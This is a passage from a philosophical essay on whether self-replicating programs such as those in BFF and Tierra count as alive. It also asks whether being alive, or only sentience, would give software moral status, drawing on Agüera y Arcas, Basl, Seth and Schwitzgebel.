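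Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. Lucky starting strings don't explain the result, because replicators took over only three times in another 1,000 runs that lasted 128 epochs, whereas a hand-written replicator took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. Random mutation doesn't explain it either, because replicators still took over in roughly 50 per cent of runs with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings.

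Replicators also arose in versions of the language Forth and in machine code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest replicator the team could write took 60 bytes. A variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none either.

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that included some of the same people, cast doubt on the explanation. They built a detector for individual replicators, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. On average, the interacting soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million tested programs, while drawing every byte at random took 29 million. But drawing programs so that about half of the bytes were instructions took only 450,000, and one further adjustment reduced this to 94,000. The adjusted method relied on people knowing which bytes would be useful.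 Still, interaction between programs is not an especially good way of finding replicators, although they need it to spread.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), random programs came to solve polynomial problems as well as copy themselves over a million epochs. The system let the better solvers interact more often but did not copy them.

### The claim that life is computation

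*Computational Life* identifies life by the rise and takeover of self-replicating programs. This usefully marks when a soup changes, but it isn't much of an argument that the programs are alive. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led the work, has since offered one. In Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, he starts from von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. To build something from a description, a machine has to follow instructions in a loop and do different things depending on the next instruction. Cells do this when their ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, read a genetic sequence and add a particular amino acid or stop. So in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* Agüera y Arcas says DNA is literally a program. He adds that any computer can emulate any other.

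He defines life as "self-modifying computronium arising from selection for dynamic stability". Computronium is anything that can support computation, including bytes in a soup. A pattern is dynamically stable if it lasts by copying, repairing or rebuilding itself, as a DNA sequence can outlast every molecule that has carried it. He accepts that this definition is broad enough to make the Earth as a whole alive.

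Other experts define life differently. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2026) sorted experts' definitions into groups and placed that of Agüera y Arcas, a co-author, under "Informational Emergence". Another group was "Relational Self-Sustaining Patterns".

Even if every organism computes, there may be more to being alive than computing. A ribosome makes a protein, which the cell can use to build itself, while a program that emulated a ribosome would produce a description of a protein. Boden could accept everything Agüera y Arcas says about instructions and still object that the program makes no protein.

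He also wrote, in the Nautilus article *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024), that life seems to arise spontaneously given an environment that supports computation, some noise and enough time. The failure of SUBLEQ already suggested that more is needed. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová then proved in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) that a world can support any computation and still not support self-replication. In their cellular automaton, computing "heads" move along a line and mark the cells they visit. A head halts when it reaches a cell marked by another head, so heads can't pass on the information that replication would require. The three designed the automaton to prove this point, and such worlds may be rare.

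Their other criticism bears more directly on whether the programs are alive. Von Neumann's machine contains the constructor that builds its offspring. In Tierra and BFF, the virtual machine or interpreter does most of the constructing, and the programs mainly copy a description. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also points out that BFF's interpreter is fixed. A defender might answer that the interpreter is the programs' physics, and that no organism makes its own laws of physics. But ribosomes aren't laws of physics; cells make them from instructions in their own DNA and could not survive long without doing so.

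*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and denies that any computational description can fully capture how an organism produces itself. This may be true, but it is not enough to rule out living software. Supporters of the strong thesis are talking about running programs, not descriptions, which aren't alive even when they describe a bacterium.

### Whether the new programs metabolise

The replicators in BFF depend on energy, and Agüera y Arcas remarks that his computer heats up when it runs them. But they have no energy supply of their own, and he concedes that "Bff has no concept of energy".

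Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, gave programs something closer to a metabolism. Their soup holds 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes in Z80 code. Each program receives 24 units of "energy" per epoch and can store up to 255. Each instruction uses one unit, and when the computer pairs two programs, the one with more units tends to run faster. One instruction lets a program take units from its partner, though a fifth of them are lost in the transfer. Self-copying programs arose again, and programs rarely took units from their partners.

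These units do more than a norn's glucose level, because they control how much real computing a program gets, and computing uses electricity. But the units only entitle a program to computing. The electricity comes from the mains, and the experimenters decide how many units to hand out. The programs therefore lack the individual energy supply that Boden requires, which Grey Walter's tortoises had because they carried their energy with them.

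Jha and colleagues call their framework "autopoietic", but the programs don't make their own boundaries. The simulator fixes their length at 32 bytes and cuts each joined pair down the middle. For Maturana and Varela, the programs would therefore be no more autopoietic than the reactions in a test tube.

The remaining sense of metabolism is the biologist's. *Computational Life* describes replication as a reaction in which a replicator meets another program, its "food", and turns it into a second replicator. This is the closest any of these programs comes to building a body, because it changes the state of physical memory. But the program does nothing to maintain the new copy. The charge in ordinary computer memory leaks away in a fraction of a second unless the hardware renews it, and the hardware does so whether the memory holds a replicator or random bytes.

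## Whether being alive would give software moral status, 1991–2026

Two arguments connect the dispute over living software with moral status. One is an argument for moral status:

1. All living things have moral status.
2. Some software is alive.
3. Therefore, some software has moral status.

The other is an argument against sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad:

1. Only living things can be sentient.
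2. No software is alive.
3. Therefore, no software is sentient.

In both arguments the conclusion follows from the premises, but the dispute over strong artificial life bears only on whether software is alive. Settling it would not establish that all living things have moral status, which is a claim about value, or that only living things can be sentient, which is a claim about minds. A living program might matter no more than mould does, even if Langton was right, and a program might still be able to suffer if Boden was right that programs are not alive.

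The argument against sentience also doesn't settle whether software could have moral status. Even if only living things can be sentient, many of them may not be, so showing that a program is alive would not show that it can feel. And a program that feels nothing could still have moral status, unless only sentient beings have it. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) discusses a counterexample to that condition from the philosopher David Chalmers, an imagined being called Spock who perceives and reasons consciously but never feels pleasure or pain. It would surely be wrong to kill Spock on a whim.

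### Whether every living thing has moral status

Artificial life researchers began to discuss what they might owe their creations long before they agreed on whether any of them were alive. In 2000 Bedau, Ray, Rasmussen and others published a list of open problems for the field, one of which was to establish ethical principles for artificial life. Thiel, Bergmann and Grey took up this problem a few years later in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life*. They noted that scientists accept strict limits on what they do to mice but not to bacteria, and asked why a natural origin should matter. They also pointed out that the rules for animal research encourage scientists to replace animals with models if they can, but that a model might become so complex that it needed protection too.

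Thiel and colleagues left open whether any software has moral status, and thought ethicists might only need to keep a "watching brief". Most of their discussion concerns suffering, and it mentions medieval theologians who thought evil angels could suffer without bodies. They planned to ask what makes something alive and then what further conditions a living thing must meet to deserve moral concern, so they did not assume that being alive is enough.

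Biocentrists think being alive is enough for moral status. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, the philosopher Moosavi reconstructs their usual defence. Watering a tree seems good for the tree, and pouring acid on a fungus seems bad for the fungus, although neither feels anything. Critics reply that this is a metaphor, or that people are projecting their own interests. Biocentrists answer that a tree's parts have functions. Its roots absorb water, so whatever helps them do so is good for the tree, whether or not anyone cares about it. This is meant to show that the tree has a good of its own, but Moosavi stresses that a further step is needed to show that people ought to take that good into account.

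Biocentrists also have to say where functions come from. A common answer is natural selection. On this view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. The philosopher John Basl uses this idea to define what is good for an organism that can't feel. Something is good for the organism if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and the organism has an end if selection favoured that end among its ancestors.

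Basl's definition is about organisms, but its reasoning seems to fit the programs in Tierra very well. Selection among their ancestors favoured copying, so by that reasoning a free block of memory would be good for them. This conclusion requires only that the programs evolve. It would be just as plausible if they were not alive, so it does not depend on the strong artificial life thesis. Simple crystals in clay may also copy themselves and undergo natural selection, but hardly anyone thinks that clay has interests.

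Basl and Ronald Sandler extend the point to ordinary artefacts. A chef's knife has a curved blade because its designer wanted cooks to rock it back and forth, so its parts have functions too. Many biocentrists reply that a knife's functions derive from people's purposes, whereas a tree's functions are its own. Basl and Sandler answer that the functions of an organism designed by synthetic biologists derive from people's purposes as much as a knife's do, yet it would be odd to say that nothing could be good or bad for the organism. They conclude that artefacts have a good of their own as well.

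A review of Basl's 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* presents his argument as a dilemma for biocentrists. He thinks that those who reject his account have no other way to show that things can be good or bad for a tree, while those who accept it must give moral status to many things that nobody wants to give it to. Applied to software, the account would give a spreadsheet program a good of its own on the same basis as a Tierran parasite. Moosavi argues that a different account of functions can exclude artefacts, though she accepts that it has limits.

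Another biocentrist, Gary Varner, tried to exclude artefacts by counting only functions that come from natural selection. By this standard, the parasites in Tierra could have interests because they evolved, but the ancestor program could not, because Ray wrote it by hand. This is a strange result, since the parasite is little more than a shortened copy of the ancestor.

In *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?* (2013), Douglas, Powell and Savulescu argue that an organism's origin makes no difference to its moral status. They were writing about organisms that scientists build from chemicals, after the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2010 that it had made a bacterium with a synthetic genome. They imagine a scientist who builds a chimpanzee embryo from scratch to experiment on the adult. Nobody would say that the chimpanzee was functioning well just because it was docile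 and a good model of human disease. They also imagine a "swamp person" who came together by chance, and so has no evolutionary history, but is otherwise exactly like an ordinary person. Such a person would deserve the same protection as anyone else.

If they are right, nobody can deny moral status to a program merely because a programmer wrote it. But Douglas and colleagues don't accept the argument for moral status either, because they think moral status depends on mental capacities. Their main objection to biocentrism is that it would give people a moral reason not to kill bacteria, which they call "wildly out of line with common sense morality".

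People's intuitions about whether microbes matter may depend on which microbes they have in mind. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think that if people discovered microbes on another planet, nobody would destroy them as casually as doctors destroy a bacterial pneumonia. This could be because the microbes would be scientifically interesting and perhaps useful, but Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think it is not unreasonable to believe that they would also have value of their own. The microbes might even be artificial, left behind by an earlier civilisation, and would not obviously matter less for that. If artificial microbes on another planet would have value of their own, some artificial life on Earth might too.

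This is a good reply to the appeal to common sense, but it supports biocentrism less than it appears to. A biologist who killed a few of the alien microbes under a microscope would hardly have wronged them. The terrible thing seems to be losing the whole kind. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest that the loss might be bad because it would remove something unique, complex and remarkable from the universe. But a cave full of rare crystals could have all of those qualities without being alive, and a living program could have none of them.

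Software is also easy to copy, so deleting one of a thousand identical programs destroys very little that is unique. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel consider whether this makes each copy less valuable, and worry that the idea could lead people to see some humans as replaceable too. Their worry is a good reason for caution about beings that have experiences, since making a happy copy of someone does not relieve the original's pain. It is harder to say what is lost when someone deletes a program that feels nothing and an identical one survives.

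The two also argue that people who create artificial life may have special obligations to it, like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet. The creator has made something vulnerable and dependent that never agreed to be so. This seems right, but only for creations that have moral status for some other reason, since a sculptor owes nothing to a statue.

### Whether only living things can be sentient

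*Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (Torrance, 2008) examined an early version of the argument against sentience, the "organic view". On this view, sentience requires a biological kind of self-organisation and self-maintenance, so humanoid robots that run on present kinds of computers are unlikely to be sentient, however intelligent they become. People would therefore owe them no moral concern for their own sake. Torrance allowed that the organic view might be wrong, but wanted machine ethicists to take it seriously. *The artificial view* (Tollon, 2020) criticised the organic view as anthropocentric. That does not seem quite fair, since the organic view can include every animal that feels. A better criticism would be that it needs a reason for limiting sentience to organisms.

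In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He questions the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Brains lack the separation between software and hardware that computers have. Neurons have to keep themselves alive, and some of their apparently spontaneous firing may prevent damaging chemicals from building up. If what a brain does depends on what it is made of, a program may not be able to do the same thing. Simulating a brain might then fail to produce consciousness, as Harnad's simulated fire fails to produce heat.

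Seth gives a separate argument for the claim that consciousness needs life, since the points above don't show it. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain continually guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they fail. Seth thinks people consciously perceive the brain's best guess. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to regulate it. He connects them with emotions and moods, which feel good or bad in a way that suits staying alive.

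Even single cells maintain themselves. Seth links this self-maintenance to perception using the free energy principle, a mathematical theory about how things resist disorder. According to the theory, they keep a quantity called free energy low, and under some assumptions that quantity can represent prediction error. Seth therefore suggests that metabolism and perception are, in some sense, the same process. He acknowledges that the theory is controversial and that his whole case may be wrong.

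Seth also distinguishes two conclusions. The modest one is that people can understand human consciousness only by considering that humans are living organisms. The stronger one is that consciousness depends on living material. His account of emotion gives some support to the modest conclusion, but the argument against sentience requires the stronger one. Even if human feelings evolved to regulate a body, something without a body to regulate might still have feelings.

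In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees with Seth that consciousness may well be biological but rejects his emphasis on prediction. A male funnel-web spider can avoid surprises for years by staying in its den, but it has to leave to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never detect whether the timing was good. Godfrey-Smith argues that both actions serve reproduction, not the prediction of what the animal will sense next. If he is right, Seth needs another way to connect consciousness with life.

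Kleiner raises a different problem in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, observing that engineers could give machines many of the properties Seth discusses. Some AI systems already use predictive processing, and some computer chips work with continuous physical processes instead of digital steps. If such properties are what matter, the theory may soon have to count some machines as alive. If its supporters respond by choosing whatever properties machines still lack, they will have to keep revising their choice as machines gain those properties. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, adds that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials now exist, and expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of.

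Schwitzgebel thinks the burden of proof lies with people who say consciousness needs biology. In a 2026 essay, *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, he describes two systems that learn flexibly, represent themselves, cooperate, and give up short-term gains for long-term goals. He thinks one could be conscious and the other not, but that this claim would need an argument. Seth would answer that such similarities are weak evidence. Language and intelligence accompany consciousness in humans, so people readily assume they do in machines too.

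Boden's denial that software can be alive does not settle the matter either. In 2009 she observed that people often assume life is necessary for mind, but that very few philosophers have tried to show it. She considered one possible argument, that thoughts might get their meaning from evolution. She doubted that life's self-organisation has to include evolution, and thought that even if it does, showing that life is strictly necessary for mind would take a further step. The argument would also be a poor way to exclude software, since programs in Tierra evolve.

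Every being known to be conscious is alive, but all of these beings belong to one family tree, so this evidence can't show which of their shared features consciousness requires. Langton found the same weakness in biology as a whole.

The argument against sentience can also go wrong by changing what "alive" means. *Only what is alive can be conscious*, an article in the magazine Noema, contrasts Seth's view with the claim by Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika that life is inherently computational. Seth uses "alive" for things that produce and maintain themselves, as cells do. A self-copying program might be alive by Agüera y Arcas's definition without doing that, so being alive in his sense would not meet Seth's condition for consciousness. If "alive" has Seth's meaning throughout, probably no present software is alive. The disputed premise is then that only self-producing things can be sentient,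 which people can debate without using the word "alive".

Recent writing on the moral status of AI seldom treats life as valuable in itself. Seth says that consciousness may bring moral status, because a conscious being might suffer, and he warns against trying to create conscious AI for its own sake. Life matters in his argument because consciousness may require it. Kleiner and Godfrey-Smith also discuss life only in connection with consciousness. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note that some theorists would rather base moral status on cognitive abilities, partly because these are easier to detect. They see the possible value of living things without sophisticated minds as a question for the ethics of artificial life rather than the ethics of AI. Life has a larger role in environmental ethics, but mostly as a reason to deny machines moral status. According to *Consider the Xenobot*, most environmental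 ethicists deny that machines have moral status, partly because machines are not alive.

### Deleting a population of Tierra programs

Suppose an operator stops a run of Tierra with 375 programs in memory and erases them without keeping a copy. If moral status depends on sentience, the operator has almost certainly not wronged the programs. Seth's view implies that they can't feel anything, and even his opponents, who think some software could be conscious, should agree about this case. For example, according to global workspace theory, consciousness depends on sharing information widely within a system, and a program that measures and copies itself doesn't do this. Only someone who thinks consciousness is nearly everywhere would have much reason to hesitate before erasing them. If evolution in some later system produced programs that could suffer, deleting or even running them might be wrong,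 whether or not they were alive.

For a biocentrist, the answer depends on whether the strong artificial life thesis is true. If it is, the operator has killed 375 organisms, but Tierra's reaper would have killed many more if the run had continued. A biocentrist who wants to prevent deaths might therefore object more to starting a run than to ending one. Most biocentrists would presumably give each program very little weight, as they must give bacteria if they take antibiotics.

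The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh hold that moral status comes from social relationships and negotiation, rather than from being alive or able to feel. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, contrasts relational views of this sort with realism, which treats both moral status and the capacity for experience as objective properties. On a relational view, it would matter who had a relationship with the programs. Erasing a Tierra run that nobody was following would probably be fine. Deleting a norn from the game *Creatures* might not be, if a player had raised it and would mourn it, even though the norn may be no more alive or sentient than the Tierra programs.

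The trouble with this view is that a society can leave out beings who ought to count. Thiel and colleagues mention the slave owners of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who bought and sold people like livestock. A relational theorist can say that the people they enslaved should have had a part in the negotiation. But that claim needs a standard for who should take part, and an obvious one is whether a being can suffer.
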